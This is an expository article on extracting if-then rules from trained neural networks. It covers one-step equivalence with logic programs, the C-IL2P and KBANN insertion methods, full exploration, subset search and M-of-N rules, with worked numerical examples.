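# Extracting Symbolic Rules from Trained Neural Networks and the Role of Negation

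## Networks, rules and logic programs

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a set of if-then rules that gives the same answers as the network, or nearly the same. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, and people can learn very little from reading them about which inputs lead to which outputs. A rule is easier to read and to dispute. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) give the typical form of a rule as "if x₁ and not x₂ and x₅, then class 1". The networks come from machine learning, while the notation and much of the theory come from logic programming, the branch of computer science in which a program is a set of such rules.

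People's reasons for extracting rules from networks have changed little since the 1990s. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, wanted to understand what a "black box" network has learned, uncover any scientific discovery in it, explain its later decisions, and reuse what it learned in another system, such as a planner. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, adds that someone who can read the rules may see in advance where the network will go wrong, which matters in air traffic control or surgery. He says that extraction does not prove that a network meets its specification, but "decompiles" all or part of the network so that someone can compare the rules with the specification, which he considers about half-way to verification. He also says that a large set of rules with many conditions each may explain little or nothing. More recently,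 *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) cites trust and accountability.

### Threshold units and layers

A neural network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection and adds up the products. A threshold unit, the simplest kind, then compares this sum with a fixed number, its threshold. If the sum is larger, the unit is on and passes on a 1; otherwise it is off and passes on a 0. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and threshold θ, the unit is on exactly when

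w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ.

A unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a weight of 1 on both connections has a sum of 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are on. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit is on only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5, one input is enough, so it computes "or". Negation uses a negative weight. A unit with a single input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of −0.5 is on when its input is off (0 is larger than −0.5) and off when its input is on (−1 is not). Some papers replace the threshold with a bias, a constant that the unit adds to its sum before comparing the result with zero. A threshold of 1.5 is equivalent to a bias of −1.5.

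In a three-layer feedforward network, signals travel one way, from input units through hidden units to output units. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The usual training method, backpropagation, relies on calculating how a small change in a weight alters the output. This doesn't work with units that jump from 0 to 1, because most small changes in a weight leave their output the same. Trained networks therefore mostly use smooth units, whose activation can take any value in a range.

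Logic has only true and false, so a network's numerical activations must be converted to truth values. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, choose a cut-off for the input and output units and count an activation above it as true and any other as false. This loses information, since with a cut-off of 0.5, activations of 0.51 and 0.99 both become true. Numerical inputs need similar treatment. For example, a body temperature can be turned into the statement "the temperature is above 38 degrees", which is either true or false. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, point out that one can replace every such comparison with its own proposition.

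### Atoms, rules and the one-step operator

An atom is a statement that is true or false and that the logic does not break down any further. In rule extraction each atom belongs to an input or output unit of the network. A literal is an atom or a negated atom, and the sign ¬ stands for "not". A rule, or clause, has a head, which is one atom, and a body, which is a list of literals that must all hold. The head stands on the left:

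h ← a, ¬b

The rule h ← a, ¬b reads "h if a and not b". Ciatto and colleagues give the example of a floor that is wet if it rains and there is no roof, which in this notation is wet ← rain, ¬roof. When two rules have the same head, either body is enough to give the head. If a rule's body is empty, its head holds whatever the inputs are.

A set of rules without any negation is a definite program. A normal program is a set of rules whose bodies may contain negated atoms. (The older term "Horn clause" is a poor guide here. For Ciatto and colleagues a Horn clause cannot contain ¬ in its body, while Lehmann and colleagues use the same term for clauses that can.)

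Rules are evaluated in an interpretation, which is the set of atoms taken to be true. All other atoms count as false. Two atoms, p and q, give four interpretations: ∅ (the empty set, where neither is true), {p}, {q} and {p, q}. Each further atom doubles the number, so ten atoms give 1,024.

The one-step operator of a program P, written T_P, takes an interpretation I and returns the heads of all rules whose bodies hold in I:

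T_P(I) = { h : P contains a rule h ← B, and B holds in I }.

Lehmann and colleagues call it the immediate consequence operator, the standard name in logic programming. For example, let P be the definite program consisting of p ← q and q ← p, q. In the interpretation {q}, the body of the first rule holds and the body of the second does not, so T_P({q}) = {p}. The atom q was true at the start but is missing from the result, because the result contains only atoms that some rule puts there. In ordinary deduction, by contrast, conclusions are added to the premises. This difference makes the operator a good match for a network, whose output layer holds only what the hidden layer sends to it.

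### A network with two atoms

Lehmann and colleagues illustrate the match with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two input units, p and q, four hidden units, here labelled A to D, and two output units, again for p and q. Its weights and thresholds are these:

| Hidden unit | Weight from p | Weight from q | Threshold | Sends to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | p |
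| B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | p |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | q |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | q |

Both output units have a threshold of 0.5 and receive their signals with a weight of 1, so each is an "or" over its two hidden units. There are only four possible inputs:

| Input | Sum at A | Sum at B | Sum at C | Sum at D | Hidden units on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | {p} |
| {p} | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | C | {q} |
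| {q} | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | none | ∅ |
| {p, q} | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | B and D | {p, q} |

In the second row, for instance, p is on and q is off. Unit C gets 1 from p and nothing from q, so its sum of 1 exceeds its threshold of 0.5 and it switches on the output unit for q. Units B and D also reach a sum of 1, but they stay off because their threshold is 1.5.

Four rules state the same table, one for each hidden unit:

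- p ← ¬p, ¬q (unit A)
- p ← p, q (unit B)
- q ← p, ¬q (unit C)
- q ← p, q (unit D)

In the rule for unit A, "p holds if p does not hold", the p in the body is the input unit and the p in the head is the output unit, so the rule is not a contradiction. When both inputs are off, the output unit for p comes on. Lehmann and colleagues label the output units p′ and q′ in their drawing of the network but drop the prime in their rules, because the one-step operator maps interpretations over p and q to interpretations over the same two atoms.

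For the same reason, one can feed the output back in as the next input. Starting from ∅, the network gives {p}, then {q}, then ∅ again, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. Starting from {p, q}, it stays at {p, q}. "One-step" refers to a single pass through the table rather than this longer run. Rules and network are one-step equivalent when a single pass gives the same result in both for every interpretation, as it does here.

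It had to agree in this case because Lehmann and colleagues built the network from the four rules instead of training it, with an input and an output unit for each atom and a hidden unit for each rule. Trained weights are rarely so tidy, and a hidden unit in a trained network need not correspond to any rule a person would think of writing. With this example, a reader can check every claim about rules and networks by hand in a minute or two.

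### Expert systems and the first extraction methods

The first work on the problem came out of expert systems, programs that answer questions in a specialist field from a store of rules. In *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, Gallant (1987) considered obtaining those rules from human experts the slowest and most expensive part of building such a system. His system, MACIE, replaced the store of rules with a network that had learned from examples. He tried it on an imaginary lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses (eight faults and "all well"). The network scored about 810 out of 1,000 on noisy test cases, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 513. It could also diagnose a hydrogen fault while both hydrogen gauges read normal, provided that the other gauges showed the pattern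 of such a fault. Users still wanted reasons for a diagnosis, and MACIE supplied them as if-then rules, even though its knowledge base contained no such rules.

A smaller example in the same paper gives an idea of how rules can come out of weights. Three possible conclusions, G1 to G3, compete, and the one with the highest sum wins. An input counts as +1 if it is true and as −1 if it is false, and an unknown input adds nothing. So far the user has told the system only that V2 is true:

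| Conclusion | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7. The two missing inputs can change the difference between them by at most 2 (1 through V1 and 1 through V3), so G2 cannot win. The system then asks for V3. If V3 is true, G1 rises to 6 and G3 falls to 0. V1 can reduce that lead by only 1, so G1 wins. If V3 is false, G1 falls to −4 and G3 rises to 8, so G3 wins regardless of V1. In the notation above, the two rules are G1 ← V2, V3 and G3 ← V2, ¬V3. V1 appears in neither because it can no longer change the result.

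Gallant's coding represents "false" as −1 and "unknown" as 0. The two-atom network uses 0 for both, so a reader of its rules cannot tell from ¬q whether q is false or unknown.

The sign ¬ can mean that an input unit is off, that a program cannot derive an atom (negation as failure), or that the atom is known to be false. When information is missing, these meanings are not equivalent, and a rule that is correct under one may be wrong under another.

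El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first extraction method to 1988, a year after Gallant's paper. This may be because they define an extraction method as one that describes the network, whereas MACIE produced rules to justify particular conclusions. As Shavlik recounts, the early algorithms of Gallant, of Saito and Nakano, and of Fu went through the ways a unit's weighted input can exceed its threshold and turned each into a rule. The number of rules could grow exponentially with the number of weights. Many more papers followed during the 1990s. Interest then declined, perhaps because interest in neural networks did, and has returned in recent years with the wider concern about opaque models. Ciatto and colleagues count 132 extraction methods for neural networks and other learned models.

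By the mid-1990s there were enough methods that the field needed a way to classify them. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed one in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, and later surveys have mostly kept its distinction based on how far a method looks inside the network. Decompositional methods find rules for each hidden and output unit, then chain these together until only inputs and outputs remain. This requires assuming that hidden units, too, are more or less either on or off. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box, feed it inputs and describe its outputs. Andrews and colleagues called mixtures of the two eclectic.

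On the two-atom network, a decompositional method would start at a hidden unit such as C. C's weights of 1 and −1 and its threshold of 0.5 give C ← p, ¬q, the output layer gives q ← C, and combining them gives q ← p, ¬q. A pedagogical method would derive the same rule without examining C, by switching on p alone and recording that q comes on. Both methods produce the same four rules here only because each hidden unit in this network responds to exactly one of the four inputs.

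## When a set of rules is equivalent to a network

The two-atom network and its four rules agree on every input. To make the same claim about networks and programs in general, one has to fix which unit belongs to which atom and at what moment to read the output. Let N be a network with one input unit and one output unit for each atom. Given an interpretation I, switch on the input units of the atoms in I, keep the input fixed, and let the signals pass through the hidden layer to the output layer. Write f_N(I) for the set of atoms whose output units are then on. The network N and the program P are one-step equivalent when

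f_N(I) = T_P(I) for every interpretation I.

The rules must agree with the network on every input, so a single disagreement breaks the equivalence. In many applications, the inputs and outputs concern different things, such as symptoms and diseases. The definition still applies, with input atoms appearing only in rule bodies and output atoms only in rule heads.

The definition compares two functions, regardless of how the program and the network compute them. Two programs with the same one-step operator are therefore equivalent to the same networks, even if their rules look different. According to *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025), early work on putting logic programs into networks aimed to make the network compute or learn this operator, T_P.

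Every program has an equivalent network, and the converse holds for any network whose inputs and outputs are on or off. Proving the first claim requires choosing weights, while proving the converse requires only a list of the network's inputs and outputs.

### From rules to a network

Hölldobler and Kalinke proved the first direction in 1994. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, give a revised version, which builds a three-layer network of threshold units as follows:

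1. Give each atom an input unit and an output unit. Set the threshold of every output unit to 0.5.
2. For each rule, add one hidden unit and connect it to the output unit of the rule's head with weight 1.
3. Connect the input unit of each atom in the rule's body to that hidden unit, with weight 1 if the atom stands there plainly and −1 if it is negated.
4. Set the threshold of the hidden unit to l − 0.5, where l is the number of plain atoms in the body.

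A hidden unit is on exactly when the body of its rule holds. If the body holds, all l plain atoms are on and contribute 1 each, and all negated atoms are off and contribute nothing. The sum is l, which is larger than l − 0.5, so the unit is on. If the body doesn't hold, either a plain atom is off and its 1 is missing from the sum, or a negated atom is on and subtracts 1. In both cases the sum is at most l − 1, so the unit is off.

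The output unit for an atom h receives 1 from every active hidden unit whose rule has h as its head. One such signal is enough to exceed the threshold of 0.5. The unit is therefore on exactly when P contains a rule for h whose body holds in I, which is the definition of h being in T_P(I).

A rule with an empty body needs no special treatment. Its l is 0 and its threshold is −0.5, so its hidden unit is always on. The proof assumes that no body lists the same atom twice, since a second p would raise l without raising the sum.

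For m atoms and n rules the network has 2m + n units, and it computes T_P(I) in two steps however many rules there are. Hitzler and colleagues also show that one can't save the hidden layer. The usual example is "exclusive or", with the rules C ← A, ¬B and C ← ¬A, B, but they find that even some definite programs need hidden units. One is

- A ← B
- A ← C, D
- A ← E, F

An example with four inputs shows why. If the input units were connected directly to the output unit for A, with weights w_C, w_D, w_E, w_F and a threshold θ, the output unit would have to be on for {C, D} and for {E, F}. This requires w_C + w_D > θ and w_E + w_F > θ, so the four weights must sum to more than 2θ. The unit would also have to be off for {C, E} and for {D, F}. This requires w_C + w_E ≤ θ and w_D + w_F ≤ θ, so the same four weights must sum to at most 2θ, and no choice of weights can meet both requirements.

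### The C-IL2P insertion algorithm

A network built in this way computes what its rules already state. It becomes more useful if it can also learn from examples, but backpropagation doesn't work on threshold units. Garcez and Zaverucha's C-IL2P, presented in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (1999), uses smooth units instead (Bader and Hitzler, *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*). Users write a preliminary set of rules into the network, train it on examples, and then extract a revised set.

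d'Avila Garcez, Zaverucha and da Silva, in *Applying the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming System to Power System* Diagnosis, spell out the insertion algorithm. It follows the 1994 construction with every weight and threshold after the input layer multiplied by a positive number W:

1. For each rule, add a hidden unit. Connect it to the atoms in the body with weight W for a plain atom and −W for a negated one.
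2. Set its threshold to (p − ½)W, where p is the number of plain atoms in the body.
3. Connect it to the output unit of the head with weight W, and set the threshold of each output unit to W/2.
4. For a rule with an empty body, connect the hidden unit with weight W to an extra input that is always on, and set its threshold to W/2.
5. Give every other connection between neighbouring layers a weight of zero. Before training, replace these zeros with small random numbers, so that the network can learn connections that the rules lack.

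Their example is a program of three rules over the atoms A to F:

- A ← B, C, ¬D
- A ← E, F
- B ←

The first rule has two plain atoms, so its hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5W, and the weights from B, C and D are W, W and −W. Its sum depends on the inputs like this:

| | D off | D on |
|---|---|---|
| B and C both on | 2W | W |
| One of B and C on | W | 0 |
| B and C both off | 0 | −W |

Only 2W is larger than 1.5W, so the hidden unit comes on only when B and C are on and D is off. It then switches on the output unit for A. If D also comes on, it subtracts W and the hidden unit goes off, because B and C together never supply more than 2W. The output unit for A may still be on, since E and F can switch it on through the second rule's hidden unit.

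Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, use the same rules to state the two conditions behind the algorithm. A hidden unit may turn on only when every plain atom in its rule's body is true and every negated atom is false, and an output unit may turn on only when at least one of its hidden units is on. Both papers write the negated atom as ~D, meaning negation as failure, but the arithmetic depends only on whether the input unit for D is off, not on why it is off.

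The size of W matters with smooth units but not with threshold units, where one can divide every sum and threshold by W without changing the result. Suppose that activations lie between −1 and 1, that A_min or more counts as true, and that −A_min or less counts as false. With smooth units, W must be large enough to keep activations out of the range in between, which counts as neither.

In the earlier rule A ← B, C, ¬D, with A_min = 0.6, each of the three literals contributes at least 0.6W when the body holds, so the sum is at least 1.8W. When the body fails, at least one literal contributes −0.6W or less and the others contribute at most W each, so the sum is at most 1.4W. A threshold halfway between these bounds, at 1.6W, is always at least 0.2W away from the sum. This threshold differs from those in the table because "false" is now a negative number instead of 0. For an activation function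 of the form 2/(1 + e^(−x)) − 1, the sum must exceed the threshold by at least ln 4, about 1.39, for the activation to reach 0.6. So W must be at least 1.39/0.2, or about 6.9.

França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2013), in *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks*, give the general bound:

W ≥ (2/β) · [ln(1 + A_min) − ln(1 − A_min)] / [k(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1].

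Here β is the steepness of the activation function (1 in the example), and k is the largest number of literals in any one body or the largest number of rules with the same head, whichever is greater. The bound makes sense only if the denominator is positive, so A_min must be larger than (k − 1)/(k + 1). This threshold is 0.5 when k is 3 and about 0.82 when k is 10, so for a long rule the units must be nearly fully on or fully off.

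d'Avila Garcez and his co-authors tried the system on a simplified power plant with two generators, two transformers and two transmission lines. They inserted rules linking faults to alarms and trained the network on examples. They then tested it on 92 single faults and 70 multiple faults, each with one of its characteristic alarms missing, and report 97% correct diagnoses, which they call preliminary. The error also fell faster in training than it did for an ordinary network that started without rules.

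However, training changes the weights, so the trained network may no longer be equivalent to the rules inserted into it. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues left extraction from the plant network for later work, but they cite an earlier report for the theorem that every trained network of this type computes the one-step operator of some program.

### From a network to rules

That some program exists is easy to show once the outputs count as on or off, and the proof doesn't involve the weights. Lehmann and colleagues call the procedure full exploration:

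1. Choose an interpretation I, switch on its atoms at the input, and note which output units come on.
2. For each output atom h that is on, write a rule with head h. Its body lists every atom, plain if the atom is in I and negated if it isn't.
3. Do the same for all other interpretations.

On the two-atom network, this gives back the four rules listed earlier.

A rule body that specifies whether each atom is true or false holds in exactly one interpretation. In the finished program, the only rules whose bodies hold in I are therefore those written for I, and their heads are exactly the atoms in f_N(I). Hence T_P(I) = f_N(I). If f_N(I) is empty, the program has no rule for I, so T_P(I) is also empty.

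This argument doesn't depend on how the network is built. Lehmann and colleagues state the result for any function from interpretations to interpretations, so it covers networks with many layers, networks whose hidden units match no rule, and networks with negative weights between the hidden and output layers. The standard C-IL2P construction has no negative weights there, though Besold and colleagues add some so that one rule can override another. A hidden unit with a negative outgoing weight helps to switch an output off, so one can't translate it by itself into a rule with that output in its head.

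The negated atoms confine each rule to its own interpretation. For the input ∅, the two-atom network switches on p, and full exploration produces the rule p ← ¬p, ¬q. Without the negated atoms, the rule's body would be empty and p would hold for every input, although the network leaves p off for {p} and {q}. Dropping the negated atoms is safe only if the network is monotone, meaning that switching on more inputs never switches an output off.

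Full exploration always succeeds because it copies out the truth table, but for the same reason it explains very little. Suppose someone builds a network from the three rules for A and B above, then applies full exploration to it. The six atoms have 64 interpretations. B is on in all 64 and A is on in 22, and full exploration writes a rule for each of these cases. The original three rules, which have five literals in their bodies, become 86 rules with 516 body literals.

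All 86 rules are correct, but each rule for B lists the state of six atoms even though B depends on none of them. No single rule for A shows that D can block it. To see this, a reader has to pick a rule for A with B and C plain, D negated, and E or F negated, then notice that the matching rule with D plain is missing. Lehmann and colleagues call such programs highly redundant and usually as hard to understand as the network itself.

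The procedure also becomes impractical quickly. Twenty inputs require 1,048,576 queries, and thirty more than a billion.

The construction can also be run in reverse to turn the 86 rules back into a network. This network computes the same function as the original but has 86 hidden units instead of three. Both networks are equivalent to both programs, so one-step equivalence can't show how a network arrives at its outputs.

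### Continuous inputs and impossible combinations

So far every input has been on or off. If an input is a measurement instead, dividing it into ranges, with an atom for each range or each cut-off, can make it impossible for the rules to be exactly equivalent to the network.

Suppose a single unit has two inputs, x and y, that can take any value between 0 and 1. Both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1, so the unit is on when x + y > 1. If each input counts as true above 0.5, the inputs (0.9, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.2) both become the interpretation {x}. The unit is on for the first, with a sum of 1.3, and off for the second, with a sum of 0.9. A program must give the same answer for both because it receives the same interpretation, so no set of rules over these two atoms is equivalent to the unit.

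Finer ranges reduce the problem without removing it. If one divides each input into equal ranges, the possible inputs form a square grid of cells, and some cells contain points where the unit is on and points where it is off. The best that rules can do in such a cell is to pick one answer and be wrong for half of it. If all values of x and y are equally likely, the errors are as follows:

| Ranges per input | Cells | Cells with both answers | Inputs that the best rules get wrong |
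|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.5% |

The error never reaches zero, because the line x + y = 1 runs diagonally across cells with horizontal and vertical edges. A cut at 0.5 causes no error for a unit that is on when x > 0.5. The error therefore depends on where the network changes its answer, which people who choose the ranges beforehand usually don't know. For such networks, we can expect only high fidelity, meaning that the rules give the network's answer on most inputs.

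The ranges also create inputs that can't occur. With ten ranges for each of x and y, and an atom for each range, there are 20 atoms and 1,048,576 interpretations. Only 100 of them are possible, since a number lies in only one range at a time. Full exploration also queries the network on the impossible ones and gets an output for each, though the training data contained nothing like them. A rule that describes such an output is true of the network but has no practical use.

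Leaving out impossible inputs can make the rules shorter. Let f stand for "the temperature is above 38 degrees" and g for "the temperature is above 39 degrees", and suppose that a network switches on h only when both f and g are on. Strict equivalence requires the rule h ← f, g. But g can't be true when f is false, and if we ignore that combination, h ← g is enough. The shorter rule agrees with the network on every temperature, though not on every interpretation. Ignoring the combination is harmless here because arithmetic rules it out. It is riskier to ignore a combination only because it doesn't appear in the training data, since it may just be rare.

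### In-between activations and later steps

Smooth units raise a different difficulty when the hidden units, as well as the output units, are treated as true or false. If a cut-off is applied only to the output units, full exploration still gives an exact table of the results.

Suppose two hidden units, with activations between 0 and 1, are both connected with weight W to an output unit whose threshold is W/2. If each has an activation of 0.3, both count as off, but together they send 0.6W, which exceeds the output unit's threshold. Rules written for one hidden unit at a time would miss this case. C-IL2P chooses W so that this case can't arise in a newly built network, but it may arise after training.

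One-step equivalence also doesn't cover what happens when the outputs become the next inputs. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) defines a different relation between networks and logic, based on the states that a network settles into. These states must represent interpretations in which the rules are true, and there must be enough of them to determine everything that follows from the rules. This relation is looser than one-step equivalence. For example, the program A ←, C ← A and the program A ←, C ← have the same final state but are not one-step equivalent. Starting from ∅, the first gives {A} and then {A, C}, while the second gives {A, C} at once, and both then stay there.

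If a network and a program are one-step equivalent, they also agree at every later step, as long as the network's outputs are rounded to 0 or 1 before being fed back. They may still never reach a stable state, as with the two-atom network started from ∅.

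## Reading rules from the weights

Decompositional extraction uses the network's weights, which full exploration does not, to find which combinations of inputs are enough to switch on each unit in turn. This gives short, exact rules for small units, but it is harder for units with many inputs and networks with many layers.

### Subset search on one unit

Suppose a threshold unit h has a weight of 2 from each of a, b and c, a weight of −3 from d, and a threshold of 3. Its sum depends only on d and on how many of the other three inputs are on:

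| How many of a, b, c are on | Sum with d off | Sum with d on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |

Only 4 and 6 exceed the threshold, so h is on when d is off and at least two of a, b and c are on.

Subset search finds this without going through all sixteen inputs. It tries single inputs, then pairs, then larger sets, and tests each against the worst case: any input that the rule leaves out may be off if its weight is positive and on if its weight is negative. A single input supplies at most 2, which is too little. Two of a, b and c supply 4, but d could reduce this to 1, so the body must also contain ¬d. All three supply 6, and d could reduce this to exactly 3, which does not exceed the threshold, so this body needs ¬d as well. It adds nothing to the shorter ones, and three rules remain:

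- h ← a, b, ¬d
- h ← a, c, ¬d
- h ← b, c, ¬d

If we drop any literal from one of these bodies, the body no longer guarantees that h is on. Logicians call such a body a prime implicant. Full exploration would have given four rules with four literals each.

The sign of an input's weight determines whether the input needs to appear plain or negated in a unit's rules. Switching on an input with a positive weight can only help activate the unit, so that input never has to appear negated. Likewise, an input with a negative weight never has to appear plain. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, point out that this makes the search much smaller, because each input has two options in a rule body (present or absent) instead of three (plain, negated or absent). With 20 inputs, there are 1,048,576 possible bodies instead of about 3.5 billion. The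 extraction method of d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay first renames negated inputs so that it has only positive weights to search. The restriction on signs applies only to single units. In a network for "exclusive or", A has a positive weight to one hidden unit and a negative weight to the other, so the joined rules contain both A and ¬A.

The number of possible bodies still doubles with each further input, so practical programs have to stop early. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four literals per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik wrote a version, SUBSET, that limits the number of rules instead. It treats negative weights separately, with an extra atom. For the unit above, it would write z ← d and h ← a, b, ¬z, where z means that an input is cancelling the effect of a and b. If several inputs could cancel it, each would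 get its own rule for z, and the rule for h would stay the same.

### Counting instead of listing

The three rules for h differ only in which two of a, b and c they name, so a single rule can replace them:

h ← 2 of {a, b, c}, ¬d

An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N listed literals hold. It is an ordinary rule when M = N and an "or" when M = 1. The list may contain negated atoms. If the weight from d were −2 instead of −3, a, b and c together could turn h on even when d is true, so h would be on exactly when at least 3 of {a, b, c, ¬d} hold. At −3 they cannot, so ¬d has to stay outside the list.

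The saving can be very large. A majority vote of 21 inputs is on when at least 11 of them are on. One threshold unit with 21 weights of 1 and a threshold of 10.5 computes it, and the equivalent M-of-N rule is "11 of 21". Ordinary rules need one body for each choice of 11 inputs, which makes 352,716 rules with 3,879,876 literals. Negated atoms do not reduce the number of rules. When exactly 11 inputs are on, any rule that fires must list all 11, because if it left one out, it would still fire with that input off and only 10 on. A rule that lists these 11 cannot fire when a different set of exactly 11 is on, so every set needs its own rule.

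The parity function, which is on when an odd number of its inputs are on, is worse. For two inputs it is "exclusive or". If a rule leaves out an input, switching that input changes the correct answer but not whether the body is satisfied, so the rule is wrong in one of the two cases. Each body must therefore list all n inputs and covers only one interpretation. Half of the 2ⁿ interpretations have an odd number of inputs on, so parity needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules. For 21 inputs that is 1,048,576, as many as full exploration would produce. Plain M-of-N rules do not shorten the list, because each one abbreviates a set of ordinary rules, which would still have to list every input.

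But a network for parity can be small. It needs only n hidden units for n inputs, where unit uₖ is on when at least k inputs are on. These units connect to an output unit with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. With three inputs, the output's sum is 0, 1, 0 or 1 when zero, one, two or three inputs are on. This network can be read as M-of-N rules for the hidden units, together with h ← u₁, ¬u₂ and h ← u₃, ¬u₄ and so on for the output. For 21 inputs this comes to 32 rules. The million rules are needed only if ordinary rules must go straight from inputs to output. The shorter rule set depends on negation, because it expresses "exactly one" as "at least one and not at least two". A network that has learned parity from examples may not have hidden units like these.

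### The M-of-N algorithm

M-of-N rules came into rule extraction through molecular biology. Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed a method for networks that start out as rules, and their 1993 paper gives the full algorithm. Their system KBANN, like C-IL2P, writes a preliminary set of rules into a network and then trains it. Besides the usual assumption that units are nearly on or nearly off, the extraction step assumes that training has not changed what a unit stands for, so the extracted rules can keep the names from the original ones. For each hidden and output unit, the algorithm works as follows:

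1. Group incoming weights of similar size, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. Drop the groups that can never affect whether the sum exceeds the threshold, and those that make no difference on any training example.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain only the biases, with steeper activation functions so that the units behave more like switches.
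5. Write the unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of literals with the threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights and the threshold with M-of-N conditions.

In their example, a unit has seven connections. Averaging gives three of them a weight of 6.1 and the other four a weight of 1.1. Suppose the threshold is 11. Two of the heavier inputs supply 12.2, which switches the unit on, but one heavier input and all four lighter ones supply only 10.5, which is not enough. The lighter inputs never affect the result, so the algorithm drops them and writes the rule as "2 of 3".

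A unit can also depend on two groups of inputs. In another of their examples, four inputs have weight 5.1, three others have weight 3.5, and the threshold is 10. The unit is on if two of the heavier inputs are on, if one heavier and two lighter inputs are on, or if all the lighter ones are on. In its last step, the algorithm writes one rule for each of these cases, where ordinary rules would need 19 bodies. If this step would produce more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the weighted form.

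Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA-sequence problems. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches where the reading of a gene begins, from 53 examples with a promoter and 53 without. The second was to find splice junctions, the borders between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, from 1,000 examples. On the training examples, the M-of-N rules matched the network's answer 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET. SUBSET needed 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, while the M-of-N method described a promoter network with 3,000 connections in nine rules. One of the nine has the same form as the rule for h above: it requires two of three listed nucleotides and none from a second list.

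The comparison favours M-of-N rules somewhat. Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET a "straw man" and had to cap its rules. They also suggest that promoters may be an M-of-N problem by nature, because a protein binds to the DNA once enough of several possible bonds have formed.

When the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules agreed with it only 31% of the time on splice junctions and 10% on promoters, which the fidelity figures don't show. Someone reading the rules to find out where the network will fail, as Diederich hoped, would miss most of its mistakes. The rules were at least as accurate as the network on new splice-junction examples, and Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction removes low-weight connections that had fitted accidents of the training data. This is useful to someone who wants good rules, but it makes the rules a less faithful description of the network.

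They also used two artificial problems with known answers. In one, an example belongs to the class if exactly two of six features are present. Expressing this takes 15 ordinary rules with six literals each, or one rule that requires at least two of the six features and not at least three. The networks started from deliberately damaged rules, and in 7 of 15 versions of this problem they could not learn even the training data. Whenever the M-of-N method learned the concept, it recovered the correct rule.

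The method requires a network built from rules. In an ordinary trained network, the weights may not form groups, and the hidden units have no names. Even in a network built from rules, training can change what a unit means, which makes its old name misleading. This is especially likely if the original rules lack a concept that the network needs.

### Rules for one layer at a time

Deep networks have many hidden layers and no rules to start from. Ciatto and colleagues distinguish local representations, where each number measures something identifiable, from distributed ones, where a number means almost nothing without its neighbours. If hidden layers are distributed, rules about single hidden units may be long, inaccurate or both. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured the extent of this problem in each layer. In a convolutional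 network, each early unit takes input from a small patch of an image, and the network applies the same weights to every patch.

Their method turns each unit into an atom by choosing a cut-off for its activation. For the unit they want to explain, they choose the cut-off that gives the most information about the network's final answer. For its inputs, they choose the cut-offs that give the most information about that unit. They then negate each input that has a negative weight, sort the inputs by the size of their weights, and consider only rules that use the first N inputs. For a unit with 128 inputs, this leaves 8,256 M-of-N rules to test, whereas an unrestricted search would have to cover 2¹²⁸ possible sets of inputs. The best rule is always among those tested if all combinations of input values can occur, but it may not be if the inputs are correlated, as they usually are in a trained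 network.

Among the candidates, the method picks the rule R with the lowest value of

L(R) = E(R) + β · C(R).

E(R) is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, and β sets how heavily complexity is penalized. C(R) measures how long the rule would be if written as ordinary rules. An M-of-N rule stands for C(N, M) rule bodies of M literals each, one for every way to choose M literals from N. The method takes the logarithm of M · C(N, M) and divides it by the largest value possible for that number of inputs, so C(R) runs from 0 to 1. The 11-of-21 rule scores 1, even though it fits on one line in M-of-N form.

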